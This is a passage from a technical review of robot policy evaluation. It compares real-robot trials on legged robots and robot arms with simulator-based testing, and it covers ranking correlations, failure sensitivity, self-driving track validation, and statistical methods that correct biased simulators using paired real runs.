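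A success rate would not have shown this difference between speed and foot placement, and a tester could measure both on a real robot. However, the simulator gave Cassie exact ground heights, so the study can't show whether a camera would have detected the edge in time.

### A four-legged robot on a roof

Dettmar and Roennau (2026) used only physical trials in *Walking on Roofs*. At the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, they built a section of tiled roof with an adjustable slope and tested a standard Unitree Go2 on it, repeating every experiment ten times.

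The team first measured the friction. A robot arm pressed one of the Go2's rubber feet onto a tile with a force of 60 N, roughly the average load on a foot during walking, and dragged it 10 cm. The sliding friction coefficient averaged 1.14 on the flat parts of the tile and 1.43 on the curved parts. The team couldn't reliably measure the force needed to start a slide, because the soft, hollow foot bent gradually before it slipped.

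Under Coulomb's law, a friction coefficient of 1.14 would let the robot stand on a slope of almost 49 degrees, but its actual limits were much lower.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Standing while the slope slowly increased | lost its balance at 27.6° on average |
| Walking uphill | fell often at 25° |
| Lying down and getting up, facing up or down the roof | succeeded up to 11° |
| Lying down and getting up, facing sideways | succeeded up to 7° |

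The manufacturer claims that the robot can climb slopes of up to 40 degrees.

When the robot lost its balance while standing, a front foot always slipped first. Standing at 27.6 degrees requires an average friction coefficient of only 0.52, but weight shifts from the front feet to the rear ones as the roof gets steeper. If the front feet carry a quarter of the load but still resist half of the downhill pull, they need twice the average, or 1.04. This is close to the measured 1.14, so a small disturbance could make them slip. Dettmar and Roennau also blame the controller, which pushed off on the slope as it would on level ground. A simulation with the right friction value could still give the wrong limit if it used a different controller.

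To measure slip during walking, the team attached reflective markers to the feet and tracked them with infrared cameras accurate to less than 1 mm. With x as the distance up the roof and z as the height above its surface, the formula is

slip = sum of the backward movements in x, over all frames in which z changes by less than 1 mm.

The height condition excludes frames in which the foot is rising or coming down. It may also exclude part of a real slip when a foot drops off the edge of a tile. Measurement noise, by contrast, inflates the total, because backward jitter adds to it and forward jitter never cancels it. If the measured position of a still foot jumped back and forth by 0.1 mm between frames, at 100 frames a second, the foot would appear to slip 5 mm every second.

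The robot's target speed was 1 m/s, and the slope varied from 0 to 25 degrees in steps of 5. According to curves fitted to the averages, the rear foot slipped about 1 cm per run on the level roof and about 10 cm at 25 degrees, while the front foot slipped about 3 cm at 25 degrees. The distance covered fell from about 70 cm to about 40 cm. Dettmar and Roennau left out the runs that ended in a fall. Those runs probably included some of the worst slips, so the average at 25 degrees is likely too low.

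The slips were sudden and often began at the edge of a tile, even on the level roof. A simulator that modelled the roof as a smooth slope would not have reproduced them.

### Blind trials of robot arms

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Toyota Research Institute LBM Team, 2025) compared policies first trained on many tasks with policies trained on only one. The robot had two arms and worked at a table, and its eight real-world tasks ranged from turning a mug upright to slicing an apple.

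The team grouped the trials into bundles in which each policy ran once from the same starting scene, in random order. To restore the scene, the evaluator laid a picture of it over the live camera image and moved the objects until the two matched. The evaluator didn't know which policy was running. Each policy had 50 trials per task and condition, and the study used 1,800 real trials in all.

After extra training on each of the five tasks that were new to them, the many-task policies did better overall than the single-task policies. For example, the many-task policy sometimes set a breakfast table, while the single-task policy never did. The advantage in success rate was statistically significant on two tasks. It was significant on four when the team instead counted how many steps of the task the robot completed. Counting steps provides more information per trial, which helps when each trial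 is slow.

Human scorers also make mistakes. A separate group rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 runs, including some from earlier rounds, and disagreed about success in 2.31% of them. That rate hardly matters when a policy succeeds about half the time, as the team intended. But if a robot failed in only 1% of runs, scoring mistakes could outnumber the real failures.

*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses similar precautions to compare policies from many developers on 18 real tasks, six for each of three two-armed robots. Rigid mounts fix the positions of the arms, cameras and lamps, and an image overlay helps the evaluator restore each starting layout. The setup also includes an emergency stop. Three people score each recording without knowing which policy produced it, and the final score is the average of their scores. Developers whose policies appear on the public ranking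 can appeal against a score.

Each policy gets ten trials per task, or 180 in all. At Pantograph's pace with six robots, testing the 30 policies the team has connected to its software would take about seven weeks. The real tasks are deliberately different from RoboDojo's 42 simulated ones, so comparing the two sets of scores doesn't directly measure the sim-to-real gap.

### Real trials compared with simulation

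| Study | Real trials | Simulated trials |
|---|---|---|
| Crowley and colleagues | none | 5,050 per obstacle |
| Dettmar and Roennau | 10 per experiment | none |
| Toyota team | 50 per task, policy and condition | usually 200 per task, policy and condition |
| RoboDojo | 10 per task and policy | 50 per task and policy |

Experiments on real robots don't require a contact model to simulate how a foot meets the floor. *RoboChallenge* (2025) reports a widespread belief that real-robot tests are necessary because reality always contains factors that a digital copy can't reproduce. But the test surface may itself be a substitute for real terrain. The contests for four-legged robots use foam 10 cm thick in place of sand and water because it is easier to clean up. Foam springs back after each step instead of keeping the footprint as sand does.

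RoboDojo keeps the light fixed in its real trials, but some of its simulated tasks vary the light and background and put up to 25 extra objects on the table. The Toyota team also limited its deliberate lighting changes to simulation. In its real trials, it changed the objects or moved the task to another robot station.

A simulated floor can have exactly the same friction coefficient in every run, but in the roof study, repeated measurements of the same kind of contact had a standard deviation of 11%. With that much variation, measurements on a ramp with a nominal mu of 0.25 would often range from 0.22 to 0.28. Running trials in random order stops drift in friction or light from systematically favouring one policy, but the success rates still depend on the conditions during those trials.

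**Falls.** A simulated robot can fall thousands of times without damage, whereas Kumar and colleagues cut short the real trials that went worst.

Even 1,800 trials are too few to reveal most failures that occur once in 10,000 runs. The Toyota team avoided changes that would make most trials fail, because such trials would reveal little about which policy was better. That makes sense when comparing policies, but it leaves out conditions that an edge-case test should include.

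A simulator can record the position and force of every foot at every step, whereas on the roof even measuring slip required a motion-capture system and a rule for deciding when a foot was on the ground.

Real trials can be too expensive to repeat, even after a team finds a mistake. After its evaluation, the Toyota team found that a coding error had scaled some of the training data incorrectly. Instead of repeating the real trials, the team checked the error's effect with a smaller experiment in simulation. The effect was small in ordinary conditions, but the corrected policy did better in changed ones.

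### From the laboratory to the workplace

A controlled trial measures only what its scoring rule includes. In August 2026, a robot beat the human world record for 100 metres at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing. But Understanding Robots reports that robots in the race ran into a barrier instead of stopping, and one caught fire. Neither would affect a score based only on finishing time.

Short trials can also miss faults that develop with age. Some of Agility Robotics' older robots occasionally shut down while crouching because a chip had gradually flexed out of position. Ten trials with a new robot would not have revealed this fault, even if the tester had carefully controlled the floor and light.

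ASTM suggests using the same apparatus twice, first in a controlled setting and then in a realistic exercise where light, weather and radio reception vary. The drop in performance shows how much the uncontrolled conditions matter, but measuring it takes more than a few repetitions. Suppose a robot completes ten out of ten laps indoors and seven out of ten in a yard at night. Even if the setting made no difference, all three failures would fall in the yard by chance about one time in ten.

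## Whether simulated failures predict real ones

Real trials are too slow to cover more than a small part of what a simulator can run, so developers rely on simulated results for the rest. How far they can rely on them depends on what they want to predict. A simulator might rank several policies correctly, predict each one's success rate accurately, or show which conditions make a policy fail. Edge-case testing depends mostly on identifying those conditions, but most of the published evidence is about ranking policies.

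Suppose a tester runs three policies for the ramp robot, with half the runs on a wet floor in good light and half on a dry floor in dim light. These are invented success rates in simulation and on a real ramp.

| Policy | Simulated, wet | Simulated, dim | Simulated average | Real, wet | Real, dim | Real average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 75% | 85% | 75% | 95% | 85% |
| B | 90% | 60% | 75% | 60% | 90% | 75% |
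| C | 85% | 45% | 65% | 45% | 85% | 65% |

The average success rates in simulation exactly match the real ones, so the simulated ranking is also correct. But most of the simulated failures happen in dim light, while most of the real ones happen on the wet floor. A developer who relied on the simulation would therefore improve the camera without fixing the slipping.

Simulation can also rank policies correctly when its success rates are wrong. If the simulated averages were 45%, 35% and 25%, each 40 points too low, policy A would still come first and the correlation with reality would still be perfect.

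### Putting policies in order

There is now good evidence that simulators can rank policies for robot arms. Kim and colleagues compared scores in MolmoSpaces, their large set of simulated rooms, with 752 real trials of picking up objects. The trials came from RoboArena, a project in which many laboratories test policies on the same type of arm. The Pearson correlation, which is 1 when the simulated and real scores lie on a rising straight line, was 0.96. The Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the scores, was 0.98. For opening and closing things such as drawers, the correlations were also positive but less certain, because there were fewer real trials.

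*RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used RoboArena to check a neural-network simulator that, like the Veo simulator, predicts the next camera images from the robot's planned movements. Each of the 4,186 simulated episodes began with the first images of a real RoboArena episode and lasted 30 seconds, and GPT-4o scored the result from 0 to 5. Across eight policies, the correlation with the real ranking was 0.989 (Pearson) and 0.970 (Spearman). The episodes total about 35 hours of robot time and took 100 hours of computing on a high-end graphics chip.

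The scoring scale matters because objects in the generated videos sometimes vanish. With a yes-or-no score, a policy that picks up the right cup is marked as failing if the cup then disappears. Jeon and colleagues told GPT-4o to look for such errors in the wrist camera's view and to give credit for progress visible from the fixed cameras. With yes-or-no scores, the Spearman correlation fell to 0.922. Partial credit makes the ranking fairer, but it doesn't show how the episode would have ended if the cup had stayed.

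Jeon and colleagues also edited the starting images to look like places such as a spacecraft, a mine tunnel and a disaster site, and report a correlation of 0.970. They had no real trials in a spacecraft, so they compared these results with RoboArena's ranking from ordinary settings. A simulator in which the new surroundings had no effect on the policies would have produced just as high a correlation.

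### Predicting success rates

Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, ran the same policies from the same starting positions in a learned simulator and on a real robot. They tested four kinds of policy on four tasks: pushing a T-shaped block, threading a rope through clips, putting a mug on a plate, and sweeping up a pile of small pieces. Each policy had 20 starting positions per task. Simulated and real scores correlated strongly on all four tasks, but policies tended to score slightly higher in simulation on every task except pushing the block.

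The comparison included partly trained versions of each policy, which makes a high correlation easier to reach because even a crude simulator can distinguish a partly trained policy from a finished one. The starting positions also came from the range the simulator had trained on, so the study provides little evidence about unusual conditions.

*Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) found a similar pattern for soft objects. When one policy learned to pack a toy, its success rate peaked after 5,000 rounds of training and had dropped sharply by 7,000, both in simulation and in reality. For some other policies, simulated and real success rates followed the same trend but at different levels. With only 16 to 27 episodes per version of a policy, chance could explain part of the difference.

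### Whether policies fail under the same conditions

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) directly tests whether simulators reproduce the way policies fail. The team matched nine tabletop tasks in three simulators, REALM, VLA-Arena and SIMPLER, with the same tasks on a real arm. They tested five vision-language-action models: π0, π0-FAST, π0.5, and two versions of NVIDIA's GR00T. There were four kinds of change:

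- **Visual:** blur, contrast, and the colour and condition of the light.
- **Layout:** objects in different positions.
- **Wording:** a rephrased instruction.
- **New objects:** things to handle that the policy had not seen before.

Each policy had 20 simulated runs and five real runs per task and kind of change. In total, the study used 11,800 simulated runs and 1,115 real ones. SIMPLER had no test with new objects and lacked two of the nine tasks.

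The next table shows how well each simulator ranked the five policies. The first five columns of numbers are Spearman correlations. For each policy, the ranking penalty takes the largest real performance gap between it and any policy that the simulator wrongly ranked above or below it. The penalty is the average of these gaps over the five policies, so 0.03 means an average gap of 3 percentage points.

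| Simulator | Visual | Layout | Wording | New objects | Average | Average Pearson correlation | Average ranking penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REALM | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.03 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.06 |
| SIMPLER | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | – | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.13 |

These correlations are much lower than those for MolmoSpaces and RoboWorld, but also less certain. A random ranking of five policies has a 12% chance of a Spearman correlation of 0.7 or more. The real ranking may also contain mistakes, because each policy had about 45 real runs for each kind of change, which leaves a margin of error of up to 15 percentage points on its success rate.

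To compare the failures, the team calculated how sensitive each policy was to each kind of change:

sensitivity = (best success rate − success rate under this change) / (best success rate − worst success rate).

The best and worst rates are the policy's own highest and lowest success rates across the four kinds of change. If a policy succeeds 80% of the time under visual changes, 70% with new wording, 60% with a new layout and 40% with new objects, its sensitivities are 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The table shows the sensitivities averaged over the five policies.

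| Setting | Visual | Layout | Wording | New objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real arm | 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| REALM | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| SIMPLER | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.34 | – |

On the real arm, new objects did the most harm to all five policies. REALM reproduced this and ranked the other three kinds of change correctly by harm. In VLA-Arena, changing the layout did the most harm to every policy, so a developer relying on it would have worked on the wrong problem. Yet VLA-Arena ranked the five policies perfectly under new wording and almost perfectly under new layouts. The invented table shows much the same pattern.

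REALM's result is encouraging but easy to overstate. Across all 20 combinations of policy and change, its simulated sensitivities had a correlation of 0.88 with the real ones and an average error of 0.11. However, the formula gives every policy one 0 and one 1, so about half of the values will be right if the simulator identifies each policy's best and worst conditions. For layout and wording alone, the average error was about 0.22. The formula also removes the size of the effect, so a policy whose success rate drops from 80% to 78% under its worst change gets the same 1 as a policy whose rate drops to 10%.

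The team had also redesigned REALM's layout test, which originally moved the surrounding objects but not the one the robot had to handle. The match with reality therefore doesn't apply to REALM as first released.

Training the policies briefly inside REALM before testing them improved the agreement, raising the average Spearman correlation for ranking from 0.70 to 0.875 and reducing the average error in sensitivity from 0.11 to 0.04. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With 20, the simulated failures resembled the real ones less than they had with no extra training, perhaps because the policies had adapted too closely to the simulated scenes. A developer needs real results to find the right amount. The extra training also changes the policy, so unless the real robot runs the retrained version too, the developer is not testing the exact policy it will use.

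*A Practical Recipe* and Majumdar and colleagues' work with edited images remain the most direct evidence that a simulator can show what makes a robot arm fail. Majumdar and colleagues used the images to rank changes of light, table and objects, and the ranking was roughly correct. But "visual changes" is a broad category, so a simulator that gets its average effect right could still be wrong about a low lamp or a shiny cup. None of the four categories covers friction.

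### Evidence from walking robots is scarce

Similar studies of terrain and friction appear to be scarce. Shi and colleagues came close with a test in which the simulated and real ANYmal reacted alike to orientation errors of 2° and 3°, but they ran it on flat ground without the simulated slips.

*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* allows a rough comparison between simulated and real failures. In the real world, only the policies trained with torque disturbances crossed the gym mat. In a simulated test of the sim-to-real gap, the success rate fell by 4.6 percentage points for policies trained with ordinary domain randomization and by 1.3 points for those trained with torque disturbances. The simulation ranked the two methods correctly, but a developer could easily have ignored a difference of about 3 points. The simulated test didn't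 include a mat, so it can't show whether a simulated mat would have predicted the falls on the real one.

*Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer* presents a method for choosing between versions of a walking policy. Late in training, the simulated score fluctuates around a steady level, so many versions look equally good. The method ranks them by the worst average score each could get if the robot's real movements differed from its simulated ones by up to a set amount. In laboratory tests with a Unitree G1 humanoid, this ranking predicted real performance better than the simulated score alone. The method helps a developer decide which version to deploy, but it doesn't identify which floors are likely to cause problems.

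Other studies compare movements rather than failures. *Towards bridging the gap* (2025) fitted a simulator to a real legged robot, after which the simulated and real robots both walked at about 0.85 m/s. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap in Parallel-Link Leg Mechanisms via Simulator-Side Dynamics Normalization* (2026) compared the force under one foot as the body pitched back and forth, and the robot's speed as it walked in circles. A simulator needs to match ordinary walking, but a walk without slips reveals little about friction.

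A simulator can also fail to predict a fall. In *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026), a neural network trained to simulate a humanoid predicted that a policy would walk stably, but the policy failed badly in the reference physics simulator. The study also moved policies from Isaac Sim to MuJoCo and tested them there on a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.25. Good results in that test show that a policy can cope with a second simulator, which may itself model wet floors inaccurately.

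### Simulated failures on a test track

The clearest attempt to repeat simulated failures in reality comes from self-driving cars. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) simulated a car turning right while a pedestrian crossed the road, hesitated and walked on. They varied when the pedestrian set off, how far the pedestrian walked before stopping, and how long the hesitation lasted. About 2% of the 1,294 simulated tests failed, meaning that the centres of the car and pedestrian came within 2.5 m of each other.

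The team chose seven of these tests to run with a real car and a pedestrian dummy at a test site in California. Two had failed in simulation, three had passed with settings close to those of failed tests, and two had passed with settings close only to those of safe tests.

| Result in simulation | Track runs | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 8 | 5 (62.5%) | 3 |
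| Passed | 15 | 1 | 14 (93.3%) |

One of the five unsafe runs ended in a collision with the dummy. An unsafe track run was about nine times as likely when the test had failed in simulation, so the simulator was useful for choosing tests. But the rates are very uncertain. The eight track runs of simulated failures were repeats of only two tests, and even if the runs were independent, the true rate of unsafe runs could be anywhere from 24% to 92%.

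Only one test that passed in simulation was unsafe on the track, but it shows that simulated safety margins can be misleading. In simulation the car stayed 5.85 m from the pedestrian, farther than in one of the tests the team considered clearly safe. On the track it came within 1.94 m. The team had chosen the test because of nearby failures, which indicated the risk when the simulated distance did not.

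To find out why simulation and reality differed, Fremont and colleagues measured what happened in four of the track runs and re-simulated each run five times from those measurements. This separates mistakes in setting up the track test, such as a dummy that starts late, from errors in the simulator. The simulated car still turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator didn't correctly model a slight uphill slope. Simulations of the same run also differed from each other despite identical settings, so some of the disagreement came from the driving software or its connection to the simulator.

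A simulated test and a real one can both fail for different reasons, which a tester who only counts matching failures would miss. The real collision happened after the software failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. Four of the other unsafe runs involved poor planning, in which the car switched between giving way and overtaking.

### Correcting the simulator's average with a few real runs

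A biased simulator can still help to estimate a real success rate if the tester measures the bias. SureSim, the method in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, does this by repeating some simulated runs on a real robot. The tester draws many scenarios from the deployment distribution, simulates all of them, and picks a few at random for real trials. The estimate is

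real success rate ≈ average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) over the pairs.

The second term is the correction, which statisticians call the rectifier. For example, suppose a robot succeeds in 880 of 1,000 simulated ramp crossings, or 88%. The tester then repeats 50 of those crossings on the real ramp. The robot succeeded in 45 of the 50 in simulation but succeeds in only 40 in reality, so the correction is 80% − 90% = −10 percentage points. The estimated real success rate is 88% − 10% = 78%. This is slightly below the 80% from the real runs because the 50 chosen scenarios happened to be easier in simulation than the other 950.

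Whether the 78% estimate is more precise than the 80% estimate depends on how well the individual pairs match. In both rows of the next table, the 50 pairs contain five simulated failures and ten real ones, so the estimate is the same.

| Simulated failures that also failed in reality | Pairs with different outcomes | Variance of (real − simulated) | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 0.09 | 8.5 points |
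| 1 of 5 | 13 | 0.25 | 14 points |

The 50 real runs alone have a variance of 0.16 and a margin of error of 11 points. With good pairing, simulation makes the estimate as precise as about 85 real runs would. With poor pairing, the tester would do better to ignore the simulator. The reason is that

variance of (real − simulated) = variance of real + variance of simulated − 2 × covariance.

The covariance measures how far real and simulated results rise and fall together. If it is near zero, the simulator only adds its own variation to the correction. More simulated runs can't fix this, because the correction depends on the 50 pairs.

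The SureSim team tested the method on a Franka arm that moved about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They made a 3D model of each object from a photograph and gave partial credit for partly completed tasks. They used 60 pairs in each experiment.

| Policy | Correlation within pairs | Variance of real scores | Variance of (real − simulated) | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy, trained on one object | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
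| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| π0, three easier starting positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

The diffusion policy's average score was 0.246 in the real trials and about 0.175 across all the simulated ones. The correction raised the simulated average by 0.058, to 0.233. With 700 extra simulated objects, the confidence interval was 14% narrower than the one from real trials alone.

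The last row matters most for edge cases. π0's average real score from the three easier positions was 98%, so the simulator had little variation to predict. A robot that is ready for use will usually have similarly little variation in its results. If it falls once in 10,000 crossings, 50 random pairs will almost certainly include no real fall, so the tester won't learn whether the simulator predicts falls. SureSim is therefore useful for estimating an average score with fewer real trials, but a tester has to choose some runs deliberately to check rare failures.

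### Which runs to repeat on the real robot

Together, these results suggest a sequence for a robot such as the one on the ramp:

1. Search for failures in simulation. Separately, simulate a random sample of scenarios from the deployment distribution.
2. Discard invalid tests and group the remaining failures by what went wrong.
3. Repeat some failures from each group on the real robot. Also repeat some passes with settings close to a failure, and some passes chosen at random. Measure the friction and light each time.
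4. Simulate these runs again with the measured values.
5. Correct the simulator where it still disagrees with the robot, for example by adjusting the friction of each region of floor as Chen and colleagues did in QuadVerse.
6. Check the corrected simulator against new real runs, then start the search again.

The last step needs new runs because a tester can adjust enough settings to reproduce almost any small set of results. Each scenario also needs more than one real run, since one scenario that failed in Fremont and colleagues' simulations was unsafe in only two of four track runs.

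For failures of perception, existing recordings can replace some of the new trials. In *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation*, Kim, Shenoy and colleagues (2021) search labelled driving data for scenes that match a simulated failure, then check whether the software also fails on the real sensor data. A robot's operator could do the same with stored camera images of dim ramps. This method doesn't work for slips, because a recording can't respond to the robot's movements.

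Repeating only the simulated failures on a real robot can reveal false alarms, meaning simulated failures that don't happen in reality, but it can't reveal real failures that the simulator misses. Finding those requires real trials of simulated passes, even though these trials will usually be uneventful. A developer who corrects the simulator using false alarms alone will keep making it more forgiving, perhaps by raising the friction until the simulated robot stops slipping, and will have no results that would lead them to make it stricter.

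Missed failures can also outnumber the real failures that the simulator finds, because most simulated runs pass. In the driving study, about 26 simulated tests failed and 1,268 passed. If the rates of unsafe runs on the track applied to all of these tests, about 16 of the failures and 85 of the passes would be unsafe in reality. The estimate of 85 is probably too high, because ten of the 15 track runs of simulated passes used tests close to a failure. The other five runs were all safe, but they are too few to show that the rate is low.

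The same calculation gives an estimate of the real failure rate:

real failure rate = share that fail in simulation × real failure rate of those repeated + share that pass in simulation × real failure rate of those repeated.

The shares have to come from the random sample, and the tester has to choose the repeated runs at random within each group. Failures found by the search and passes chosen because they nearly failed don't belong in this formula, although they are the best runs to check for errors in the simulator.

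Randomly chosen passes take a long time to check. At Pantograph's pace, the 59 clean runs needed to support a 5% limit would take one robot more than three days.
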